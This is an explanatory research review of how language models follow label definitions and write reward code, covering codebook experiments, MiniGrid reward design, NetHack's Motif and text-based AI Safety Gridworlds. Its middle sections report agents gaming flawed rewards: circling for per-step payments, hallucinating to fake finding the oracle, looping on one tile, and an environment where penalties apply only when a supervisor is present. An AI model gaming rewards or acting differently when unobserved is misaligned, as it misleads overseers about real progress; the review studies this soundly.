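Still, the definitions evidently helped Mistral-7B on the Pakistani data, where its F1 score was about 0.55 with the correct codebook and 0.44 with only the label names. Moving the definitions to other labels made its answers much worse, and most of them matched neither the old meaning nor the new one. On the protest data, the correct definitions made almost no difference (0.64 with them and 0.65 without), and the model mostly kept to the original labels when the definitions were moved. It may already get most of the information it uses from names such as "march" and "rally".

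### What training and examples change

Mishra and colleagues also repeated the audit after training two models on the human labels. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Dataset | Follows supplied definition | Matches original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Protests | −3.92 | +10.81 |
| Mistral-7B | Violence in Pakistan | −0.18 | +29.44 |
| Mistral-7B | Manifestos | −0.12 | +7.78 |
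| Llama-3.1-8B | Protests | −2.97 | +9.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Violence in Pakistan | +1.15 | +18.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Manifestos | +1.96 | +4.63 |

Agreement with the original labels rose in every case, by 4.63 to 29.44 points. Definition adherence fell for both models on the protest data and rose reliably only for Llama on the manifestos. The other three changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The models' ordinary F1 scores improved on all three datasets, so a researcher who checked only those scores might have concluded that the models had learned to follow the codebook.

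Labelled examples in the prompt had a much stronger effect than the definitions. For each text, the researchers retrieved the most similar training texts and showed them to the model with their labels. When they moved the definitions but kept the examples' original labels, Mistral-7B's F1 score against the new codebook was between 0.021 and 0.025. When they relabelled the same examples to match the moved definitions, the score rose to between 0.485 and 0.704.

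This doesn't mean the examples taught the model what the new definitions meant. On two of the datasets, a program that just chose the most common label among the retrieved examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that the examples gave Mistral-7B under the original codebook. The model may have done something similar with the relabelled examples.

Definitions could still limit the influence of misleading examples. In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues swapped only the labels PROTEST and RALLY on the examples. Without a codebook, Llama-3.3-70B changed 69% of its protest and rally labels to the other of the two. With the original codebook in the prompt, it changed only 20%. For Mistral-7B, the codebook reduced the share from 64% to 44%. (The codebook prompt also included a list of valid labels, which may explain part of the difference.)

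A teacher who rewrites a definition should therefore update the examples too, or the model may keep applying the old rule. But as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, the audit tests whether a model accepts a different name for a category, not whether it can learn a new boundary. Teachers are more likely to specify whether strikes count as a "protest" than to redefine "march" to mean a rally.

### More detailed codebooks

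Definitions can improve a model's labels even if they don't fully control them. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on political events. The models had to classify what one party in a news report did to another, using a codebook of 15 categories with some fine distinctions. For example, if an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the category is "threat". Carrying out the strike is "protest", and ending it after negotiations is "yield".

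With only the label names, the models had an average F1 score of 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. An earlier system, in which researchers had turned the codebook into hand-written statements and a decision tree, scored 0.824, so on this task it still helped to have people operationalize the categories.

The improved answers were also unstable. When the researchers reversed the order of the entries in the detailed codebook, 21.2% of the answers changed, although every name and definition stayed the same. Accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%, so the instability would not have been visible in overall accuracy.

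The models did badly when the researchers swapped the names, with F1 scores between 0.064 and 0.191 depending on the prompting method. In one case, the altered codebook used the name AID for threats, but the model answered THREATEN when given a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree.

These scores probably overstate how much the models relied on their own concepts. The researchers changed the names at the head of each entry but left the original names elsewhere in the prompt, including in an instruction to classify a "protest to request" as PROTEST, so a model could follow that instruction and be marked wrong. He et al. acknowledge that the test can't separate the effect of familiar names from the effect of conflicting instructions.

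### Substituting one definition of "toxic" for another

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied a change that a teacher might really make by asking nine models to find toxic or hateful posts in datasets that define these terms differently. One definition of hate speech covers only attacks on a group or its members because of attributes such as race or religion. A definition from online gaming also covers sarcasm and veiled insults.

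They first asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. They then measured how similar this explanation was to each dataset's definition, using six programs that turn text into numerical vectors. Across nine models and six datasets, models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately. The partial correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). This calculation removes average differences between datasets, so an easy dataset can't create the correlation by itself.

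A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. So a teacher can learn only a little about how a model will label from the model's own definition, which fits the finding that models can define a concept correctly and misapply it. The match also may not cause the accuracy, since a generally better model might both write a better explanation and label more accurately.

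Casanova and colleagues then looked at how often a better prompt corrected a mistake. The models were first given only the name of the task and labelled 80.3% of posts correctly. Adding the dataset's own definition raised accuracy to 82.0%. Across all the prompts that added definitions, examples or both, the models corrected only 34.8% of their initial errors. They corrected 20.8% of the errors they had made with more than 90% reported confidence.

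Some of these errors would be hard for anyone to correct. The gaming data includes messages such as "noob" and "bot", whose toxicity depends on a conversation that the model can't see. A mistake in the dataset's labels would also count as an error that the model didn't correct. The 34.8% figure therefore measures how much prompting helps, and only indirectly how strongly models rely on their own concepts.

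Finally, the researchers gave the models definitions from the wrong datasets. The table shows four of the six, with the correct definition for comparison. "Labels changed" is relative to the answers without any definition, and "bias" shows whether a model applied the label too rarely (negative) or too often (positive), in percentage points:

| Definition | Accuracy | Labels changed | Bias | Stated confidence |
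|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | 11.3% | Reference | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, Fox News comments (narrow) | 82.6% | 17.5% | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Hate speech, Twitter (narrow) | 78.5% | 23.1% | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| General toxicity (broad) | 81.1% | 9.2% | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity (broad) | 76.4% | 13.3% | +13.1 | 88.5% |

Narrow definitions made the models label fewer posts as toxic, and broad ones made them label more. Confidence stayed close to the 87.0% that the models reported without a definition, even when the definition was wrong for the data.

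Casanova and colleagues note that a model has no basis for detecting that a definition is the wrong one. Its confidence concerns whether a post fits the definition in the prompt, so a teacher can't use high confidence as a sign that the definition matches the data.

### Why models resist some definitions and follow others

Models rarely followed a definition that had been moved to another label, but the labels they assigned changed when they were given a different definition of "toxic". The choice of models can't easily explain this difference, because Mishra and colleagues and Casanova and colleagues both tested Llama-3.3-70B and a version of Mistral-7B.

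A better explanation is that people already use "toxic" in both narrow and broad senses, so a model can follow a new definition by selecting one of them. Because nobody uses "march" to mean a rally, a model can follow a definition that requires this only by overriding what it has learned about the word.

Results with neutral names support this explanation. When He and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as LABEL_1 and LABEL_2, the models had an F1 score of 0.566 with short definitions and 0.519 with the detailed codebook. When they swapped the names instead, the scores fell to 0.105 and 0.081. The models could use the definitions reasonably well unless a familiar name suggested a different answer. However, the original names left in the prompt exaggerate this contrast.

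Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of PROTEST and RALLY but kept examples in the prompt that followed the old codebook. Replacing the familiar names with neutral ones raised Mistral-7B's F1 score against the new definitions from 0.22 to 0.48. On the Pakistani data, where they swapped the definitions of assassination and terrorism, neutral names raised it only from 0.37 to 0.40, so familiar names are just part of the problem.

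Models can also do badly when the teacher keeps a concept's name but changes its boundary, as small models did with the rule about elephants. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. In one task, the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Entailment normally means that the second sentence *must* be true if the first is. The researchers made some of the definitions slightly wrong, for instance by saying that the second sentence is only *possibly* true. An annotator who followed this definition would label many neutral pairs as entailment. GPT-4 scored 0.83 against the usual labels with both the correct and the altered definitions, which suggests that it kept using the standard meaning.

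When Mohammadi and colleagues swapped the definitions on this task, GPT-4's average Matthews correlation coefficient fell only from 0.83 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement with the answer key and 0 is chance. The paper's discussion implies that the key kept the usual labels. If it did, GPT-4 mostly kept the usual meanings, because a model that followed every swapped definition perfectly would have averaged −0.2. That average assumes three equally common labels, which have five wrong arrangements. Three of them leave one definition in place and give a score of 0, and the other two move all three and give −0.5.

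Mohammadi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models generally favor the supplied definitions in such conflicts. LLaMA-3 follows the swapped definitions in an example they print, but GPT-4's averages on this task suggest the opposite.

GPT-4 declined to answer when the definitions were completely wrong, because they conflicted. One of them described a contradiction as a case where the second sentence must be true. Declining was more useful because the teacher can see from it, as from a parse failure, that something is wrong with the explanation. But GPT-4 declined on only one of four datasets, and the other three models never did.

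The evidence therefore fits the idea that models follow a definition more readily when it matches a way people already use the word. For "fragile", a definition that includes laptops and circuit boards should be fairly easy to follow, since people often call them fragile. A rule that anything with a blue sticker counts as fragile should be harder to follow. This remains a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varies only how familiar the definition is.

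The experiments also measure different things. Mishra and colleagues count how often a model follows the new definition, while Casanova and colleagues count how many labels change. Suppose a new definition should change the labels of 250 out of 1,000 posts, and a model changes 150 of those and no others. The change rate is 15%, but the model followed the definition on only 60% of the posts where it mattered. If the definition should have changed only those 150 labels, the same change rate would mean perfect adherence. A change rate of 9% to 23% shows that definitions have an effect, but to calculate adherence we would also need to know which posts the two definitions classify differently.

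### Larger and newer models

Larger models don't consistently follow definitions better. In a smaller version of the audit, with 200 documents and one rearrangement per dataset, Llama-3.3-70B followed the supplied definition 24.5% of the time on both the protest data and the Pakistani data, while Mistral-7B followed it 16.5% and 6.0% of the time. But Llama also matched the original labels more often, at 57.0% on the protest data and 45.0% on the Pakistani data, compared with 56.0% and 15.5% for Mistral. On the manifestos, Llama never followed the supplied definition and matched the original label 49.5% of the time.

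Casanova and colleagues found no steady improvement with size either. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, corrected 44.2% of its initial errors, while Llama-3.1-70B corrected 31.3% and Qwen-2.5-72B 27.8%. Mistral-Small was also easier to mislead. With the Twitter definition of hate speech, it corrected 73.7% of its errors but changed 21.0% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

The newest model in these experiments dates from early 2025, and most of the models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026. He and colleagues caution that larger frontier models may behave differently. Newer models may follow unusual definitions more closely, or decline to answer more often when definitions conflict, but we can't tell from the rates measured here.

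## Whether generated reward code keeps the intended meaning during training

When a model misapplies a codebook, it mislabels some texts but usually does no further harm. A mistake in reward code can do more harm, because training can steer an agent towards the cases the code gets wrong, as in the workshop example. But reward code can also fail for reasons unrelated to the teacher's concepts, so a failed agent doesn't prove that the model misunderstood a word.

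Suppose a teacher asks for a robot that stacks boxes without putting any on fragile objects. The reward code could contain:

- A *design error*. The code identifies fragile objects as the teacher would, but it also pays the robot a little for every movement, so the robot drives around all day.
- A *factual error*. The code treats thickness as if it were in centimetres, but the data gives it in millimetres.
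- A *conceptual error*. The code reads the data correctly and pays for the right events, but it counts only glass and ceramic as fragile.

An engineer can often find a design error by watching the robot and a factual error by reading the documentation, but finding a conceptual error requires asking the teacher about cases where the two concepts differ.

### Reward code for a key and a door

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, write reward code for 13 simulated tasks. Nine of them use MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The environment gives about 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing before that, so the agent needs shaping, as the stacking robot did.

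Claude received a description of the task, the number for each action, and the fields its code could read, such as the agent's position and what it was carrying. It had to write a function that kept the environment's own reward and added one-time bonuses for useful steps. The environment's reward already defined success, so Claude only had to help the agent reach it.

The function then ran on dummy inputs in a *sandbox*, a restricted space for running untrusted code. As in Text2Reward, the model received the error message after a crash or syntax error and tried again, here up to three times. The sandbox did not check what the function rewarded.

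Some factual errors would also go undetected. In the functions Wang and colleagues published, a Python command reads each field and returns a default value if the field doesn't exist. If Claude invented a field called "door_open" and set the default to false, the code would run and always treat the door as shut. The missing definition of "fragile" in Aha's Prolog program could go unnoticed in much the same way.

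In the simplest condition, an agent trained for 3,000 episodes on Claude's first working function. In the revision condition, an agent first trained for a trial of 500 episodes. If it succeeded less than 95% of the time, Claude received its old code, the success rate, the average reward, a diagnosis and a list of common mistakes, and wrote a new version. After up to three rounds, a fresh agent trained on the final code. The table shows average success rates over ten runs:

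| Task | No added reward | Claude's first code | Revised code | Code by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 64.3% | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
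| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The 58.3% for DoorKey-8×8 is an average over agents that mostly succeeded either nearly always or hardly ever, with a standard deviation of 47 points. To find out why, the researchers trained agents on five of Claude's reward functions, using five random seeds for each. They attributed 96% of the variation to the choice of function, with a 95% interval of 66% to 100%. All five functions had passed the sandbox.

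### How a small payment can ruin a task

One of Claude's reward functions for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so fifty steps in any direction earned as much as reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

A theorem from 1999 by Ng, Harada and Russell helps explain why some bonuses are safe and others are not. Let Φ(s) be a score for how promising state s is, and let γ again set how much future rewards count. Suppose the added reward for moving from s to s′ is:

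F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F does not change which behaviour is best. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of F is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. An agent therefore can't earn more by going back and forth between the same states.

Wang and colleagues interpret one-time bonuses as a rough version of this. If Φ rises by 0.2 when the agent picks up the key and by 0.3 when it opens the door, the agent can collect at most 0.5 points, however long it wanders. A reward given at every step keeps adding up until the episode ends.

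Another function for the same task contained a less obvious version of the error. It gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step the agent carried the key while the door was shut. Carrying the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door, which would end the per-step reward. The agent succeeded in 29% of its trial episodes. After three revisions, the final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

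The researchers attribute part of the improvement to new code that tracks the agent's progress across the grid. But in the version they print, that code records the farthest column the agent has reached and adds nothing to the reward. The improvement more likely came from removing the reward for carrying the key, although Claude also changed the penalties and raised the bonus for the door.

The original function rewarded the right events, so nothing in it suggests that Claude had a mistaken concept of a key or a door. The fault was a design error, which Claude made even though the prompt clearly said to give each bonus only once.

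### Forty-nine faulty functions

To find out which errors were common, Wang and colleagues took 49 functions that Claude had later revised, from all the environments, and gave each one a label for its main fault. The table sorts their labels into the three kinds of error:

| Fault | Kind of error | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Paid too much for repeated steps | Design | 23 |
| Paid too little to guide the agent | Design | 1 |
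| Misread the environment or its interface | Factual, judging by the examples | 17 |
| Mixed or no clear fault | Unknown | 8 |
| Divergent concept | Conceptual | None identified |

Misreadings included code that mixed up the action numbers and code that used fields the environment didn't have. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, but a function might treat it as a move in some direction, even though the prompt had listed what each number meant.

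The count of zero conceptual errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had no label for them. If Claude had rewarded the wrong thing because its concept differed from the intended one, the researchers would probably have labelled the function a misreading or a mixed case. The tasks also left little room for conceptual errors, because the simulator defines what counts as a key, a door or a goal, and so settles any borderline case. Code for "tidy" might contain many more conceptual errors.

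Even the counts for the other kinds are approximate. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelling the same functions independently, agreed with them on 35 of 49. It matched all 17 misreadings but only 15 of the 23 cases of excess reward. Misreadings were more common in the grid worlds, and excess reward was more common in simulated robots. The sample contains only functions that went through revision, so it doesn't measure how often Claude's first attempts were faulty.

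### What the revisions depended on

Claude might have improved its code simply because it had another chance. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the revision prompt. One version gave Claude only its code and the numbers from the trial, and another added the list of common mistakes, including per-step rewards, confused action numbers and bonuses that were too small. The full version also included a diagnosis of the particular run, such as a warning of reward hacking if the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%.

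| Task | Numbers only | Numbers and list | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 68.6% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.5% | 70.7% | 86.7% |

With about ten runs per condition, the benefit of the diagnosis over the list alone could be due to chance on both tasks, but the list clearly helped on KeyCorridor. Extra training can't explain the gains from revision, since Claude's first code for DoorKey-8×8 averaged only 57.9% even when agents trained for as many episodes as the revision condition used in total.

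Much of the improvement therefore came from people who knew in advance what tends to go wrong. A general list of mistakes can cover design errors, such as giving a reward at every step, and factual errors, such as getting the meaning of action 0 wrong, because these are mistakes whoever the teacher is. But it can't include what a particular teacher means by "tidy".

Some of the help given to Claude was counterproductive. In a small test with three runs per condition, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers removed the reward hacking warning, which suggests that the warning had led Claude to rewrite working code. In another test, with five runs, success on the same task rose from 55% to 87% when they removed the written descriptions of events. Some of the descriptions mentioned irrelevant objects, and Claude had written bonuses that were too specific.

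Revision did little on four of the nine grid tasks. On BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom-N6, no reward code, including the code written by a person, raised success to even 1%. On ObstructedMaze, the revised code did no better than the first version. Agents in FourRooms did best with no added reward. Revision helped on UnlockPickup, but agents still failed about three times in four, and writing three functions independently and keeping the best one worked as well as revision.

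### The hallucinated oracle

A language model can also supply a reward without writing code. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used the preferences of Llama 2, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters, to train agents in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. The game often displays short messages such as "The door opens." The method turned Llama's opinions of these messages into a reward in four steps:

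1. The researchers collected messages from games played by another agent and formed about 500,000 pairs.
2. Llama 2 compared the messages in each pair and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither.
3. A small neural network learned to give each message m a number r(m) that predicted these choices.
4. A new agent played the game and earned r(m) when a message appeared, provided r(m) was above the median.

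The formula for the third step gives the probability that Llama prefers message a to message b:

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If r(a) is 1 point higher than r(b), this probability is about 73%.

Like the one-time bonuses in MiniGrid, the reward had to discourage repetition. The researchers divided it by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game, so the second appearance earned an eighth as much reward as the first. Without this rule, agents got stuck in loops, going after objects they couldn't use with their controls.

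The results support the view that models can supply concepts a formula misses. An agent trained only on Llama's preferences achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. It also killed its pet in about 33% of games, compared with 99% for the agent trained on the score. Killing the pet earns points, but most human players wouldn't do it. (The figure of 33% varied a lot between runs.)

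In a harder task, the agent earned an extra reward for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. An agent trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time. Klissarov and colleagues watched it play and found that it almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate, so that other monsters looked like random characters. If it avoided fighting and survived long enough, one of them would look like the oracle, and the environment would mark the task complete.

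The researchers call this *misalignment by composition*, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone lead to bad behaviour together. The reward based on Llama's preferences trained the agent to survive for thousands of turns, and the reward for the oracle led it to spend those turns looking for a hallucinogen. The agent trained only on the reward for the oracle never learned to do this.

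The error was in the game environment's test, not in Llama 2's concept of the task. The test checked only whether a nearby character looked like the oracle. In ordinary play, only the oracle does. Appearance and identity differ only when the agent hallucinates, which few designers would think to check. This was hidden misgeneralization in code that people had written, and it counted as success in the official success rate.

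Llama's preferences still affected whether the agent found the flaw. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. A teacher could not have predicted this by comparing the two prompts. When the task was corrected so that success while hallucinating didn't count, agents trained with the original prompt still sometimes found the oracle, but less often.

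Two other cases from these experiments could be conceptual errors. In one, Llama 2 was prompted to prefer agents that "engage in combat, for instance by killing monsters". The resulting reward favoured the message "Really attack the little dog?", which refers to the player's pet. With the default prompt, attacks on pets had been among the least preferred events. Most players who asked for combat would not mean this, although attacking a dog is literally combat. In the other, Llama 2 was prompted to prefer agents that maximize their gold, and the reward favoured the message "You hear someone counting money." That may be a word association, or a reasonable guess that gold is nearby.

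Neither case is conclusive. Klissarov and colleagues compared how the rewards ranked messages but did not report whether the agent trained for combat attacked its pet more often. They also did not ask players which events should count as combat.

### Whether training brings an agent closer to the hidden objective

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studies whether more training corrects an agent that exploits a flawed reward or makes it worse. It uses text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. Here the language model is the agent, and people wrote the rewards. Some of the environments have both an *observed reward*, which the agent trains on, and a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designers wanted.

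In Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps of a track, but the observed reward is given for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so an agent can earn it by stepping on and off a single tile instead. In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a penalized area. The observed reward deducts the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always deducts it.

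The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The table shows the two largest. The figures after training are approximate:

| Task and model | Observed before | Hidden before | Observed after | Hidden after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7B | −24.2 | −23.1 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35.2 | −28.7 | 22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50.0 | −56.0 | 25 | 10 |
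| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −62.5 | −62.5 | 40 | 25 |

(The 7B figures for Absent Supervisor after training describe two of three runs, because the third made little progress. The 14B runs ended before training had fully converged.)

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training widens the gap between the two rewards, and the table supports this. They also write that training fails to improve the hidden reward, but by their own figures it rose in all four rows, because the untrained models could barely play. Training made the agents better by the designers' standard, but the observed reward rose more, so anyone who saw only that reward would overestimate the improvement.

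Larger models did not clearly solve the problem. The researchers say that the gap in Absent Supervisor narrows at 14B, but it is about 15 points for both sizes in the rounded figures. In Boat Race, both models ended up repeatedly stepping on and off one tile.

Completing laps earned slightly more observed reward than that loop. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that received no training on the task, completed laps and averaged 24 points of observed reward and 48 of hidden reward, while the loop earned about 22 and 0. The smaller models found the loop first and stopped exploring. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, and two changes to the training method didn't fix this.

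These experiments provide less evidence about explained goals than about flawed rewards, because the prompts deliberately left the goal out. The one exception was a test without training, in which a one-sentence instruction to complete laps raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden reward from −9 to 22. Çağatan and Zhao play down this result because Qwen3-235B-Thinking did better without any instructions, but that compares two different models. They did not test whether the improvement would last through training on the observed reward.

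In another environment, a tile marked "I" can shut the agent down, and the designers want the agent not to avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the tile for an item to collect, walked into it and concluded that it had picked the item up. Its hidden reward still averaged 41, about the maximum. An agent can therefore score well even on a measure it never sees while making a factual error, if the error happens to produce the right behaviour.

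### When the teacher's concept is the only standard

All of these studies had a measure of success that didn't depend on the language model. MiniGrid registers when the agent reaches the goal, and the gridworlds have hidden rewards. In NetHack, the environment's test was wrong, but the meaning of "finding the oracle" was clear enough that the researchers recognized the trick and corrected the test. Eureka and Text2Reward relied on benchmark scores or on people watching videos.

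A teacher who asks for a "tidy" room has no such measure. The simplest substitute is to have the model write both the reward code and the success test, much as language models did in LEARN-Opt, but the same concept may then shape both. If the model treats a room as tidy when nothing is on the floor, a robot that piles everything on the bed will get a high average reward and a high measured success rate. The reward hacking warning from the key and door experiments requires high reward with low success, so it would never appear. The warning could catch the agent that walked in circles only because the goal's location was specified in MiniGrid.

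Leaving out the success measure can be worse. Two of the tasks Wang and colleagues used, in which simulated robots run, have a score but no test for success. Their program recorded every episode as a failure, so high scores without recorded successes triggered the warning in each round, and Claude responded by removing useful parts of its code. On the task with the one-legged Hopper, agents trained on the revised code scored 525, compared with 882 for agents trained for the same number of episodes on the simulator's own reward. The researchers then replaced the warning with one based on whether scores were rising or falling, which stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the results.

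The teacher can also watch the episodes and judge them. Three rounds of trials in DoorKey produce 1,500 episodes, which would take more than four hours to watch at ten seconds each. A teacher who watched only ten would notice the circling agent, but could easily miss a conceptual error that appears only in unusual cases, as in the kitchen example. The hallucinating agent was easier for researchers to discover because its behaviour looked strange in almost every game.

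## How far people share concepts with one another

A teacher who doesn't trust a robot with fragile objects could hire a person instead, but that person might not count laptops as fragile either. If people also disagree about which things a word covers, a model that differs from its teacher may be no worse than a human pupil.

### Variants of "finch"

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested whether people share even simple concepts. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about animals and half about American politicians. Each participant got one target word, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other animals or politicians. For each pair, participants chose which of the two was more similar to the target, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

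The researchers asked every question twice, and people repeated their first answer 88% of the time, so they were not just guessing. The researchers then used a statistical model to sort people into groups, each representing one variant of the concept. The model is weighted towards a small number of groups, but members of a group must answer alike, apart from the inconsistency people show when answering the same question twice.

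Samples of up to about 100 people per word produced 5 to 13 variants for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A sample can miss rare variants, so the researchers also used a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. They conclude that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns.

This would matter little if nearly everyone had the same variant. If group k contains a share sₖ of the population, the chance that two random people belong to the same group is:

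Σ sₖ²

If three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of people, the chance that two people picked at random belong to the same group is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%. In the experiment, the chance was between 14% and 70% for animals and between 13% and 33% for politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, found similar numbers of variants. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful.

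Marti and colleagues also report that two people agreed 50% of the time on average, and between 33% and 62% depending on the word. These figures are hard to interpret because, with only two options, the share of matching answers across all pairs of people can't fall much below 50%. The 33% must therefore measure something other than that share.

A bigger problem for a teacher is that the experiments measured what people associate with a word, not which things they apply it to. People who gave different answers about finches may still call exactly the same birds finches. *Avoiding Conflict* discusses a related distinction between the ability to refer to objects with a word and other knowledge of the word, and cites brain disorders that damage one but not the other.

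An older experiment by William Labov, which Marti and colleagues cite, bears more directly on whether people share concepts. Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and that they disagree more about unusual vessels than typical ones. The extensions of different people's concepts may therefore match well on typical cases and differ near the boundary.

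### People and models with the same codebook

Labelling texts is a more direct test of extensions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ask whether models and people using the same codebook are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, and that models disagree among themselves on the same texts as people do.

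They took a yes-or-no category, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study at random. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled the texts without discussing them. So did 13 models, ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

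Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The table shows the averages, leaving out Mistral-7B, which did worse than the other models:

| Studies | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The lowest figure in the first row is well short of 0.61, so the description "equivalent" suits some of these models better than others.

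To find out where the disagreements occurred, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one of the three people's labels and called a text clear if the other two people agreed on it. In the first group of studies, the average model matched the third person on about 89% of clear texts, and the published agreement rates imply that the other two people did so on about 92%. In the second group, both figures were about 81%. So the models disputed a label that two people shared little or no more often than another person would.

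When two people disagreed, the average model matched the third person about 65% of the time. Picking one of the two answers at random would match 50% of the time, because exactly one of them must agree with the third. The models tended to match the majority even on difficult texts.

This is better evidence for the optimistic view than the earlier codebook experiments with small models. It includes a test on the same Pakistani data with a detailed codebook. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels (0.64 and 0.67) more closely than the three researchers did (0.46). But the dataset dates from 2015, so some of it may have been in the models' training data.

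The results don't show that models share people's concepts in general. Both the people and the models had a written codebook, whereas a teacher may give only a sentence. GPT-5.5 also helped write the main codebooks, which could have made them easier for models to follow. However, the strongest models also did well with three codebooks from other researchers. Because the main test used random texts, it can't show what would happen if an agent sought out the cases where its concept was wrong.

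### Which people to compare with

The human coders had no training or trial rounds, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. A model that does as well as untrained coders might still fall short of trained ones.

For two of the studies, they also recruited specialists with PhDs and compared them with online crowd workers, using 20 texts per study. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least:

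| Who is compared | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| A specialist and a model | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| A specialist and one of the researchers | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| A specialist and a crowd worker | 68.3% | 65.8% |

On the easier texts, models look much better than crowd workers and slightly worse than specialists. The crowd workers' lead on the harder texts may be due to chance, because there were so few texts.

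The most useful comparison for a teacher is between the model and the person who would otherwise do the job, with both given the same explanation. That person could normally ask questions, such as whether laptops count as fragile. Nakamura and colleagues did not let their coders ask questions, because the models had only the codebook. This made the comparison fair, but the coders probably did worse than they would in practice.

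Models may agree with people less than people agree with one another when a concept depends on knowing a particular community. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI stories across five African communities, a model and human annotators assigned categories to culturally relevant passages. The model's F1 score against the annotators was 0.46, while the annotators scored 0.67 against one another.

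### When the teacher has not decided

All these comparisons assume that the teacher's concept either covers a given case or doesn't. But if a researcher hasn't decided whether strikes count as protests, for example, a model can't be right or wrong about how to label one.

Halterman and Keith propose two tests of whether a codebook is complete. It should cover every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant, and two experts working separately with only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. Meeting these standards can take a lot of work. The CAMEO scheme took about six months to develop, with three to six people working on it at various times.

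Many of the codebooks in the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues would fail the second test. The three researchers agreed no more than chance would predict when coding "emotive rhetoric" in parliamentary speeches (α = −0.02). One speech that divided them thanked a colleague for running "such an effective campaign". Nakamura and colleagues suggest that such texts make it unclear whether conventional politeness counts as emotive. If the codebook doesn't specify this, disagreement with a model isn't evidence that the model has the wrong concept.

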